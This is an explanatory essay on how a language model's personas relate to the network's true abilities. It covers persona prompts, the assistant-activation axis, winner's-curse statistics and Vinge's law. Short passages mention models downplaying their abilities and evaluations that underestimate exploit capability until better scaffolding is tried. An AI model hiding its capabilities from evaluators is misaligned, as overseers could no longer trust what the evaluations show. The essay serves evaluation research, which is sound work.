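# What a Language Model's Characters Show About the Model's Abilities, and What the Model's Abilities Show About Its Characters

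## One network, many characters

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and a single network can write in the voice of almost any speaker. Suppose a user asks one how long a stone takes to fall twenty metres. If the request opens with "You are a ten-year-old", the reply may be a guess, such as "Really fast, maybe five seconds". If it opens with "You are a professor of physics", the model will probably set the distance equal to half the acceleration of gravity times the time squared, and get about two seconds. The same weights, which are the numbers a network acquires in training, produce both answers.

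Someone who saw only the child's reply could easily underrate the system that wrote it. People who assess AI systems face this problem all the time, because they want to know what the network can do and must judge it by what a character did on a particular occasion. The network is the trained model with its weights fixed, apart from any prompt. A character is the speaker or agent that the network's output portrays in a given context. How much a character's performance shows about the network depends on how the network comes to produce a character.

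### How a prompt fixes who is speaking

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as a conditional distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is the text so far, or context. A program around the network draws one token from the distribution, which is called sampling, then adds it to the end of the context and runs the network again. Repeating these steps a few hundred times produces a page of prose.

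Whoever runs the program can make the draws more or less predictable by setting a number called the temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the network gives "two" a probability of 60%, "three" 30% and "five" 10%, the draws follow those figures at a temperature of 1. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), which tests language models at chess, uses a default temperature of 0.3. At that setting, "two" rises to about 91% and "five" drops to about 0.2%. At zero, the program always takes the most likely token. At any temperature above zero, the same character can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, so a single reply is weak evidence even about the character.

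The context, not a separate setting, determines who is speaking in this loop. The words "You are a ten-year-old" are tokens like any others, and they make some continuations more likely (short words, a cheerful guess) and others less likely (an equation). An instruction that assigns a character is called a persona prompt. The rest of the conversation influences continuations in the same way. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the opening description is necessarily brief and that later turns extend or override it, so a user can steer the system into a role quite different from the one its designers intended.

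The part is also less definite than an actor's. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it, whereas a language model produces each answer to fit the previous ones. If the user asks what the object is and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that is equally consistent with its earlier answers. Similarly, the context at any point leaves open a range of possible characters, and each new token narrows that range.

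### The default character of a chat model

Developers first train a network only to predict the text in a very large collection of books, web pages, code and conversations, which produces a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why such a simple task teaches the network so much. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a network needs some version of long multiplication. To continue a story in which a woman asks an ex-colleague to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, it needs to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. A base model has no fixed character. It will continue a physics lecture or a child's diary, and it may follow a question on its own with more questions, as though the text were an exam paper.

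A base model can serve as a rough assistant if the context looks like a conversation with one. Marks and colleagues cite an early system that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. Developers now also use post-training, in which they run the network on dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the weights to make the assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. The result is a chat model, whose default speaker is the assistant character. Because post-training changes the weights, a base model and the chat model made from it are strictly two networks, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

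*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examined what this default looks like inside the network. The researchers had three openly available chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, among them consultant, ghost and leviathan. In each role, the model answered the same 240 questions under five different persona prompts. The researchers recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token, and averaged them over the replies that stayed in character. Each role's average is a point in a high-dimensional space, and the researchers looked for the directions along which these points differed most.

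In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters at one end to roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other. The default assistant was very close to the reviewer and consultant end, 0.03 from the edge on a scale where 0 and 1 mark the outermost roles. On each of the next nine directions, it was well inside the range. Lu and colleagues then defined an "assistant axis" as the difference between the default's average activation and the average for the roles, and found that it affected behaviour. When Qwen was told to play an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that it was a language model developed in China. When the researchers shifted its activations away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo.

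Much of this seems to predate post-training. Gemma's base model gave nearly identical main directions when run on the same replies. When the researchers pushed base models along the axis, the models more often completed "My job is to" with the work of a therapist or consultant. Post-training apparently selects an existing region and, as Lu and colleagues put it, "only loosely tethers" the model to it. The models stayed near the assistant in conversations about code but moved away from it in conversations with distressed users or about the model's own nature.

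The axis measures how assistant-like a speaker is, not how skilled it is. Lu and colleagues chose their 240 questions to bring out differences of attitude (one asks about people who take credit for others' work), and few have answers that can be marked right or wrong. In a separate experiment, they stopped the activations of Qwen and Llama from falling below the assistant's typical value on the axis. This reduced harmful replies to prompts designed to provoke them by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Other experiments, which use expert prompts, directly test whether a physicist character solves more physics problems than the default.

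Later work suggests that dividing a model's characters into one default and many alternatives is too simple. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) broke the activations of a small chat model, Gemma-3-4B, into simpler components. They compared the default assistant, four assigned personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog named Poppy), and characters in stories that the model wrote on request. The assigned personas kept a core of components associated with the assistant, which the story characters lacked. Only a handful of components directly induced assistant-like behaviour, so that part of the evidence is thin, but the key findings also held in a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. If they hold more widely, the prompts "You are a ten-year-old" and "Write a story in which a ten-year-old answers" test different things, and the first probably produces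 something closer to the assistant playing a child.

The default also varies with language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares English with thirty other languages and finds that the axis points in a partly different direction in each. A threshold set on English text would classify the model's ordinary state in all thirty as drift from the assistant.

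Post-training can affect a model's predictions even when the assistant isn't speaking. In one test, the model predicts the user's side of a conversation in which a coin toss decides whether the assistant will get a harmless or a harmful task. The base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 treats the coin as fair. The post-trained version gives extra probability to whichever side leads to the harmless task, and *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports the same bias in three families of open models. We therefore can't assume that a chat model plays a character the way its base model would have written it.

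### Where the distinction comes from, and how much of it is needed

In a 2022 blog post, the pseudonymous writer janus distinguished the network, a "simulator", from the characters it produces, which the post called "simulacra". The post compares the network to the laws of physics. Students who pass an exam and students who fail it all obey those laws, so one student's failure doesn't reveal a flaw in the laws. Researchers at the time often asked a model a question in one form and took the answer as the measure of the model, but on janus's view they had tested only one of its characters.

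A year later, Shanahan and colleagues brought the idea into the academic literature and combined it with the more familiar notion of role play. They did this partly so that people could talk about a chatbot's apparent beliefs and wishes without attributing any to the network. They also remark that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of those of all the characters it can produce, an early and informal version of the inference from a character's abilities to the network's.

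Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, keeps the distinction between the model and its characters but prefers to call them the substrate and the entities that run on it, because some of the characters imitate nothing that ever existed. Milička notes that people use a name like "ChatGPT" loosely, for the default character, the underlying model, or the model together with its sampling settings and web interface. Milička takes "Language models can do X" to mean that someone has found an entity based on the model that does X, and "Language models cannot do X" to mean only that nobody has found one yet.

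Some readers think "simulator" suggests too literal a picture. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* gives the example of ChatGPT reviewing nonexistent films in the voices of famously truthful characters such as Spock. The post argues that a faithful simulation of a truthful person would admit to never having heard of the film, but ChatGPT wrote confident reviews. Plain text prediction explains this better, because people who have not seen a film rarely post online to say so. Commenters replied that the model may be simulating Spock in a world where the film is real. That would make the reviews consistent with simulation, but if one can always adjust the imagined world to fit the output, the simulator picture does not predict much.

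The dispute matters less for questions about ability than it might seem. Inferring the network's abilities from a character's performance requires that the weights stay fixed while the context changes, and that someone can check the output. Both conditions hold in the falling stone example, whether one describes the network as simulating a physicist, playing one or completing text in the manner of one. The inferences also do not depend on whether characters are explicitly represented inside the network, a question on which Shanahan and colleagues take no position.

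### Ascribed and displayed ability

We need to distinguish how able a character is supposed to be from how well it performs. Ascribed ability is the level of ability that the prompt or story gives the character. Displayed ability is how well the model's output as that character does on a task that can be checked. A prompt's writer can set ascribed ability as high as they like with a word or two.

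The chess ability ascribed to a character can differ greatly from the model's own. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), the blogger Dynomight matched a range of language models against the chess engine Stockfish in November 2024. Every model was told to be a chess grandmaster and choose its next move, so the ascribed ability was the same for all of them. Nearly all of them played badly. The exception was an older model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which played competitively against Stockfish's lower settings.

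A chess grandmaster has an Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, of about 2500 or more. In their 2025 tests, Kolasani and colleagues estimated a rating of about 758 for the strongest model, OpenAI's o3 at its low reasoning setting. A prompt that called o3 a grandmaster would overstate the strength it showed in those tests by about 1,700 points.

However, poor moves from a supposed grandmaster do not show that the network is incapable of better ones. Dynomight's *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (2024) summarises the odd results and partly explains them. The successful model was continuing the text of a game, and recasting the task as a chat made play much worse. With more elaborate prompts, the chat model GPT-4o recovered much of the lost strength without any change to its weights.

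Marks and colleagues discuss a similar ambiguity in fiction. When a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. The ten-year-old's answer of five seconds for the falling stone is very likely part of the character, since the same network answers correctly as a professor. When a grandmaster character blunders, the cause is harder to identify, because the prompt asked for strong play and the blunder might come from the network's limits or from the wording of the request.

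## The two inferences stated exactly

A correct answer from a physicist character and a blunder from a grandmaster character are both evidence about the network, but they support different conclusions. We need two quantities to state the difference exactly.

The first, written a(c, b, T), is the expected score of character c on task T within budget b. A task is a kind of question with checkable answers, such as school problems about falling bodies. The budget covers how long the model may reason, how many attempts it gets and which tools it may use. The expected score is an average over all questions of that kind and over the randomness of sampling, so it is a fixed number that a test can only estimate. The letter c stands for the whole text that sets up the character, so two wordings of "You are a physicist" count as two characters.

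The second quantity is the network's ability, A(b, T), the highest expected score that any character or prompt can reach with the weights fixed:

A(b, T) = max over all c of a(c, b, T)

A model can read only a limited number of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so there are finitely many prompts. At least one must score highest, though nobody could try them all.

### One inequality with two uses

The largest number in a collection is at least as large as every number in it. For every character c, then,

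a(c, b, T) ≤ A(b, T).

Suppose that on problems about falling bodies a ten-year-old character would average 30%, the default assistant 80% and a physics professor 85%. The first inference is from a character to the network. A character's success is a lower bound on what the network can do, so we can infer from the professor's average that A is at least 85%. The second inference is from the network to its characters. If we somehow knew that A was 90%, we could conclude that no character would average more than 90%, even one the prompt described as brilliant. Both inferences use the same inequality, and both require the same budget for the character and the network, because a professor with a calculator may well outscore the best character without one.

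The inequality also depends on defining ability as the best score. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper about transferring capabilities between models, instead counts a capability as present if performance, averaged over a range of questions and prompts, stays clearly above a baseline. If the three characters above made up the whole range of prompts, with equal weights, the network's score would be their average, 65%. The professor would score 20 points higher than the network, so neither inference would hold.

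The two inferences concern the best performance a model can achieve, though its average performance is probably the better guide to what an ordinary user will get. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) makes a related distinction between average performance, which takes large samples to measure, and the best an AI agent can achieve. It describes the second as a pressing objective in testing the most advanced systems.

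### What a failure leaves open

The ten-year-old character's score of 30% is also a lower bound on the network's ability, but a useless one, because the network's best character could score anywhere from 30% to 100%. A character's failure therefore doesn't show that the network cannot do the task, even if the character is supposed to be an expert.

Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous writer experimenting with OpenAI's GPT-3, wrote, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." In the great majority of cases where GPT-3 seemed to fail, Gwern eventually found a prompt and settings that worked.

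Barnett and Thiergart apply the same reasoning to safety testing in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded in 5% of cases on a test of exploiting a common kind of software flaw. Other researchers then built a different set-up around the same model, and it succeeded in 71% on a single attempt. The second set-up changed the budget as well as the prompt, so the 5% figure may still have been accurate for its own budget. But anyone who took it as the model's limit would have badly underestimated the model.

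A single wrong answer can have an ordinary cause, such as an unlucky draw in sampling. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) also lists ambiguous wording and marking programs that misread the reply.

A low score can even be a sign of ability. On 200 true-or-false questions, guessing gives 50% on average, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of about 3.5 points. A character that scored 10% would almost certainly be using the right answers to avoid them, and anyone could get 90% by reversing its replies.

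### What holds by definition and what needs evidence

The inequality is true by definition, so no experiment could refute it, and we can't use it to predict anything until we have a number to put in it. One good character is enough to supply that number for the lower bound. The upper bound is harder to use, because it is informative only if we can estimate A without testing every character. If we had to test them all to find A, we would already know every score it was supposed to limit.

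Sometimes we can. Suppose that someone draws a random ten-digit number after training has ended and keeps it secret. Without tools, no character, not even an all-knowing oracle, has a better than one in ten billion chance of naming it. The limit comes from what information reached the network, so we can work it out without running any prompts.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a more general argument of this kind. It sorts a system's inputs into classes, where the system cannot tell apart two inputs in the same class and so must treat them the same way. Consider a model whose tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, converts capital letters to lowercase. "Polish" and "polish" reach the network as the same token. If half the test items have a capital, every character will average exactly 50% when asked which ones do, because a persona prompt cannot restore the missing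 distinction.

Other limits depend on how much the model may write before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, cite theoretical results showing that transformers, the design behind most current language models, cannot solve many problems that require a sequence of steps if they must answer in a single pass. This limit applies to every character that has to reply at once, but not to one that may write out its reasoning first.

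More often, people estimate A from the best results found so far. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, assume that personas cannot exceed the limits of the model's architecture and training data. Their example is OpenAI's Ada-002, whose basic arithmetic is limited even though it imitates mathematics teachers well. An estimate like this is useful, but it depends on how thoroughly people have searched. Anyone who estimated GPT-4o's chess strength before Dynomight tried more elaborate prompts would have set the limit too low.

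The inequality a ≤ A does not imply that a network can also play every level below its own, meaning that for every score s between zero and A there is some character with a(c, b, T) = s. The inequality would also hold for a network whose every character scored 85%. Mahran's argument partly supports this further claim. A system cannot act on a distinction it misses, but it can in principle act as though it had missed one that it registers. However, Mahran's proof assumes that the system can compute whatever outputs this coarser behaviour requires, and a trained network may not be able to.

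Playing a level of ability also takes more than reaching the right average score. A program that spoiled half of the professor's answers at random would lower the score to about 43%, but the mistakes would not resemble those of a real pupil. Milička and colleagues used simulated children to test whether a network can reproduce the abilities of, say, a four-year-old.

### What can spoil the lower bound

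The first inference is safe if we know a character's expected score on the task we care about. In practice, though, we have a test result, which can be too high for several reasons.

A character that guesses at random on four-option questions will average 25%. If a character knows some of the answers and guesses evenly among the options on the rest, the share it knows is (s − g)/(1 − g), where s is its score and g is the guessing rate. With g at 25%, a score of 70% means it knows 60% of the answers.

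Guessing also explains why the definition uses an expected score instead of a single success. Unless the program excludes unlikely tokens, sampling at a temperature above zero gives every possible answer some chance of appearing, so almost any network could produce a correct one by luck. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore counts a task as within a model's capability only if the probability of success within the computing budget is high enough to rule out lucky guesses. A single success is stronger evidence when the answer is long, because a model is much less likely to guess a correct page-long proof than the right choice out of four.

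Memorised test items cause a different problem. If the network saw the questions and answers in training, a character may recite them. It then gets those items right, but its score doesn't show how well it would do on the wider task. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that adds by looking up sums in a giant table, and would fail on any sum missing from it. The usual check is to change the details of the question. If a character says that an object takes two seconds to fall twenty metres, a likely textbook example, it should also say that a fall of thirty-seven metres takes about 2.7 seconds.

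The prompt can also contain the answers. This affects the definition of A as well as the test, because A is a maximum over all prompts. For any fixed list of 200 questions, some prompt contains the answer key, and a network that can copy from it would score close to 100%. We therefore have to exclude prompts that contain the answers or choose a task with too many answers to fit in a prompt. For example, there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so a prompt of ordinary length cannot list all their products. It is less clear whether to allow a prompt that explains long multiplication. The tester has to decide and should state the decision along with the budget.

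Finally, a test uses a limited number of questions. If a character's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its score on n independent questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 70% and 200 questions, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points, so an observed score of 70% would give roughly 95% confidence that the true accuracy was at least 65%. With only 20 questions, the standard error would be about 10 points.

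### Picking the best of many personas

That calculation assumes the tester chose one persona in advance. But A is a maximum, so the natural way to estimate it is to try many personas and report the best, which makes sampling error worse.

Suppose a tester tries 20 personas, each with a true accuracy of exactly 70%, on 200 questions. Their scores will vary around 70% by chance, with a standard error of 3.2 points. Any particular persona has about a 4% chance of scoring 76% or more, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about even. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best persona should score about 70 + 1.87 × 3.2, or 76%.

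The tester might report that the "Nobel laureate" persona adds six points when it adds nothing. The usual error margin doesn't prevent this mistake, because it doesn't account for how the persona was selected. For a score of 76%, it gives a lower limit of about 71%, which is above the true accuracy of every persona in the experiment.

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, derive its size for public rankings of language models, and their formula also applies to personas. When the leading candidates are truly tied, the winner's expected overstatement is about δ/√N, where N is the number of questions and δ depends on how many candidates are tied and how much their answers vary. In the example above, δ is about 0.86, so reducing the overstatement to one point would take about 7,300 questions.

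The formula accounts for candidates tending to fail on the same questions, which matters a great deal for personas of a single network. An unusually hard set of questions lowers all their scores together and gives none of them an advantage. If the scores of any two personas have a correlation of ρ, the expected overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the best of the 20 would score about 74% instead of 76%.

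The remedy is to choose the persona on one set of questions and measure it on another. In the example, the winner's expected score on 200 fresh questions is 70%, because its luck on the first set doesn't carry over. If the personas do differ, choosing on the first set will tend to find a good one, though not necessarily the best. Either way, the fresh score is an unbiased estimate of the chosen persona's expected score, and subtracting a margin for sampling error gives a sound lower bound on A.

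*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends this separation to social scientists who compare prompts. It notes that the model can't learn the test questions, the usual concern in machine learning, because its weights stay fixed, but that the researcher's choice of prompt still biases the result.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect on 14 benchmarks by ranking models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The top model's score was off by 2.38 percentage points on average. For cases where no new questions are available, they propose a statistical correction based on drawing many smaller samples from the existing tasks, ranking the models again in each, and measuring how far the winners' scores exceed their scores on the full set. Rescaled to the full number of tasks, this correction reduced the average error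 to 0.73 points.

Prompts show the same pattern. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), models rewrote their own prompts, and a program kept the version that scored highest on a set of 8 to 256 questions. Across nine settings, the gains on held-out questions were smaller than the apparent gains by about the amount that chance alone would imply.

### What it means to have a capability

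Even a perfectly measured A may not be what people mean when they say a model is capable of something. The difference is clearest for an ability that no ordinary prompt elicits. Under the definition used so far, such an ability counts towards A if and only if some admissible prompt, however strange, would elicit it within the budget, regardless of what the weights contain.

Cognitive scientists approach the question through the distinction between competence and performance, which Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics in the 1960s. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does. Infants, for example, drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when psychologists showed them puppet shows in which some objects floated, they stared longer at the floating ones. They knew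 something about gravity but lacked the motor control to show it. On this view, a model may fully have an ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal, and the experimenter has to find a test that gets around whatever keeps the ability from showing.

But Firestone treats some failures as more than superficial. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs but never mastered the grammar. Firestone also cites nine image-recognition networks that learned many abstract visual puzzles but did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Differences in eyesight or in the available answers could not explain the gap.

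If a model still fails after testers have removed the likely obstacles, its failure is real evidence of a limit. The failure still doesn't establish a bound in the sense of the inequality, because the testers may have missed an obstacle.

Millière and Rathkopf apply the distinction to language models and define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. One of their examples is a grammar test in which Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Hu and Frank also measured directly which sentence the models assigned a higher probability, and this method often gave better results. The knowledge was in the network's probabilities, but the character answering the question didn't always express it.

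Small networks trained on a form of addition can develop a general method for it while older, memorised answers still interfere with their output. On Millière and Rathkopf's account, such a network has the competence. But A would still be low if no prompt could stop the interference, so competence in their sense can exceed A.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin offer a third account, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises: a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model counts as trying when its output is best explained as directed at the task, so the account does not assume that the model has a will. The full definition requires only that the model reliably succeeds when it tries under some set of background conditions, such as a prompt, a sampling method or even a tokenizer. Success under an odd prompt therefore counts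 as much as success under an ordinary one. Unlike a best score, this account requires an attempt, which excludes coincidental successes.

They propose a behavioural test for whether a model is attempting a task. The output should change when the question changes in a relevant way and stay the same when only the wording changes. A model told to reply "57" to everything gets 23 + 34 right but gives the same reply to 24 + 34, so it is not adding.

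The test also helps with weak characters. If the height of the fall goes from 20 to 80 metres, the professor's answer should double, from about two seconds to four. A ten-year-old character who answers "maybe five seconds" both times is not attempting the physics, and Harding and Sharadin would discard its failures instead of counting them against the network. A more careful portrayal is harder to classify, because a child character whose guesses rose with the height but were always wrong would pass as making an attempt, even if the network was computing the right answer and then changing it. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone will not always show what an output is directed at, and that researchers may have to look inside the model.

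Their account has trouble with a model that never tries. They imagine one trained so thoroughly against a certain kind of output that no prompt could get it to try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that the training had removed the ability. One repair they mention is to require some action that the model has a reasonable probability of taking and that would lead to success. On the amended account, as on A, the model lacks the ability. A competence theorist could still say that the ability was in the weights.

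Retraining such a model might bring the ability back, but for Harding and Sharadin, as under the definition of A, a network with changed weights is a different network. They allow that if very little retraining restores the ability, that is indirect evidence that the original network already had it.

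## Why authors cannot write characters much smarter than themselves

The rule that no character can outperform its network has an older counterpart in fiction, with the author in place of the network. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge encountered it early in his career. In 1966 *Analog* published his story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee in a secret government laboratory whose intelligence a computer has raised to the human level. Olson notes in *Singularity*, a review of Vinge's career, that the chimp mainly wants to read. The obvious sequel would have followed the first human to get the same treatment.

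Vinge never wrote that sequel. He once tried something similar, but John Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge tells the story in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* and concludes that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He adds an option that Campbell had not mentioned, showing them when they are senile. With these devices, the writer never has to supply superhuman thoughts.

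Vinge believed the difficulty went beyond fiction. He argued that nobody today can work out what happens after technology produces minds greater than ours, and he called that point a singularity. In *Vernor Vinge*, an interview in Lightspeed, he says that Mark Twain would need only a day or two to understand the twenty-first century, but that nobody could explain it to a goldfish. His later novels avoid the problem by assuming that superhuman intelligence is impossible in certain parts of the galaxy, which he calls a magical assumption.

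### The law and the principle

*Vinge's Law*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, states, in AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's rephrasing, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. An author who knew how such a character would think would already be that smart. A companion article, *Vinge's Principle*, claims that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one.

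Arbital treats Vinge's principle as the nonfictional form of Vinge's law, but predicting a real person is a different task from inventing a character. Someone predicting a real grandmaster has to name the move the grandmaster will make. An author inventing a grandmaster can use any of three equally brilliant moves, which makes the task easier, but the author still has to find one of them using only their own ability at chess. Every move the character makes is one the author came up with, so Vinge's law follows from the same reasoning as the inequality between character and network, while Vinge's principle needs a separate argument.

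### The Deep Blue argument

Arbital's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov recalls that he narrowly won an earlier match and that IBM then doubled the machine's processing power.

Suppose an ordinary club player could predict Deep Blue's exact move in any position. She could then make those moves in her own games and play at least as well as Deep Blue. Since she doesn't play that well, there must be positions where she can't predict its move. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't play at its level either, so in building a machine that could, they gave up the ability to foresee its moves.

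The argument only rules out predicting every move. Many chess moves are easy to foresee, such as recapturing a queen, and our club player might guess Deep Blue's move correctly 90% of the time. Over a forty-move game, she would still get about four wrong, and a single bad move can lose a game. If her errors were independent, her chance of getting all forty right would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. So a person can predict a strong player's moves quite well and still play far worse.

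The argument also requires a domain where it is possible to play better than the predictor. An adult can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly. A superhuman player could then never beat that adult, and could surprise them only by choosing between equally good squares. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the same exception for domains simple and closed enough that we already know the best play.

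Chess is not that simple, but even there a player's strength is an average over many positions. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes positions that Stockfish misjudges, although it can easily beat any human over a whole game. It overvalues an advantage in pieces that never turns into a win, while a person can see that the game is a draw. In such positions, the weaker player may well foresee the stronger one's mistake.

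A person could in principle predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper, as one reader of Arbital objected. If the program examines 100 million positions to choose a move and the person needs a minute for each, a single move would take about 190 years. But the person could also play the predicted moves, and so play as well as Deep Blue, only very slowly. The objection therefore shows only that we have to compare the two players given the same amount of time. Arbital's version already requires the predictor to work without machine aid, and it should include a time limit too.

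The same reader doubted whether a machine that only searches faster than we do is really more intelligent. We don't have to decide that to answer questions about ability. Deep Blue outplays the person at a few minutes per move, but the person would play just as well if they had the program and 190 years per move.

### Predicting the result without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky can't predict Kasparov's moves, and he would guess the same move for either player, the best one he could find himself. His belief that Kasparov is a great player amounts to expecting that Kasparov will probably win.

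Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. As we become more convinced that a player is far better than we are, we become less sure of the player's moves and more sure of the outcome. To show how much our confidence in the moves can differ from our confidence in the outcome, the article describes an imaginary program, RandomBlue. In each position, you assign a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue draws its move at random according to those probabilities. If you know nothing about chess, you can give each of the 20 legal first moves 5%.

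Your expectations about the next move are now the same for both programs, but you expect a much easier game against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, whereas such a move from RandomBlue is probably a poor one that came up by chance.

People who evaluate a stronger player move by move can therefore badly misjudge that player. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game go. Human professionals thought AlphaGo was making mistakes, partly because they expected a strong player to build a visible lead in territory early. AlphaGo was playing to win by any margin, and the final result was better evidence of its strength than the professionals' opinion of its moves.

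An observer should defer more when the gap in ability is larger. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that an opponent who is only somewhat better than you will sometimes blunder, and that you will sometimes be right to think so. But if the former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen seems to blunder against them, most people should assume that they have misread the board.

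### How authors cheat

Novelists do write convincing geniuses, and Yudkowsky describes several ways to do it in the *Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*, a series of Tumblr posts. katydee (2014) recommended the series on the forum LessWrong in a post of the same name. Arbital summarises three of the guide's methods.

An author can plant the solution in advance. If the heroine is going to escape with a magnet in chapter twelve, the author can go back and put one in her bag in chapter three, so that she seems to improvise with whatever she happens to have. An author can also choose the problems. A detective will break every code he meets if the author uses only codes they can break themselves. And an author can declare that a plan works, even though many ideas that seem excellent fail in real life. The character then gets credit for foresight that nobody had to exercise.

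Arbital also cites the science-fiction writer Larry Niven's observation that a character can take seconds over a puzzle that takes the author months to compose or solve. An author might spend three months on a courtroom speech that the lawyer delivers without preparation. Niven still found it very hard to write superhumanly intelligent characters, because making a character think faster than the author is easier than making it think better.

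Each of these methods takes work. "You cannot get something for nothing," Yudkowsky writes, and he blames Hollywood's unconvincing geniuses on screenwriters who try to avoid that work. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* lists the traits they use instead, such as a British accent, a fancy vocabulary and bad luck in love. In the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, a supposedly brilliant AI tries to exterminate life on Earth by attaching rockets to a city, lifting it into the sky and dropping it. In December 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares asked the language model GPT-4o whether Ultron could have found a more effective method, and it replied with a long list. GPT-4o could improve on Ultron's plan, even though the film presents Ultron as far more capable than anyone would have considered GPT-4o.

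### Which tricks survive a check

The tricks work in fiction because the author controls the world as well as the character. A network writing a novel has the same control and can use the same tricks. It loses that control when someone else sets the task and checks the answer.

Declaring success no longer helps. A network can write that the professor's program ran perfectly the first time, but anyone can run the program to check. If it crashes, the network has only described the professor as a genius. A prompt such as "You are the greatest programmer alive" is the same kind of declaration, made before the work. It doesn't make the code correct, though it may change what the network writes, and some of the changes may be improvements.

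Planting also fails if the user supplies the problem, because the network cannot add a hint to the question. A tester who put hints in the prompt would be doing part of the work. Even in the network's own story, planting is harder for it than for a novelist, because it produces tokens in order. It can return to chapter three only if the program around it allows for drafts and revisions. Otherwise it has to write the magnet into chapter three before it has written the escape.

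It is harder to catch an author who makes a character look clever by choosing the problem, because the character's answer can be correct. Suppose a network is writing a story about a mathematical prodigy. It multiplies two prime numbers, 7,919 and 6,841, and gets 54,173,879. In the story, the prodigy glances at 54,173,879 and names its two factors. A reader with a calculator can confirm the answer, but the network only had to multiply, which is much easier than finding the factors from the product. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a study of how people might use text-predicting networks safely, mentions the factors of very large numbers as something far easier to check than to produce. So an assessor needs to know who picked the question as well as whether the answer is right.

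A character can benefit from extra time its author spends thinking. If the network writes ten pages of reasoning and then has the professor give the answer in one line, the professor's speed is fictional, but the answer is just as correct as if the professor had visibly worked on it all week. The professor still can't do better than the best the network can do with ten pages of reasoning.

The Deep Blue argument also applies to networks. A network that could predict every move of a far stronger player could play at that player's level by continuing the record of a game. If its predictions are uncertain, it may play more like RandomBlue, because it also chooses moves by random draw. Even if its probabilities fairly reflect what it can tell about the stronger player, they don't guarantee strong play, because some draws will land on moves that player would never have made. This doesn't settle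 whether a network can outplay the people whose games it learned from.

### A textbook from the future

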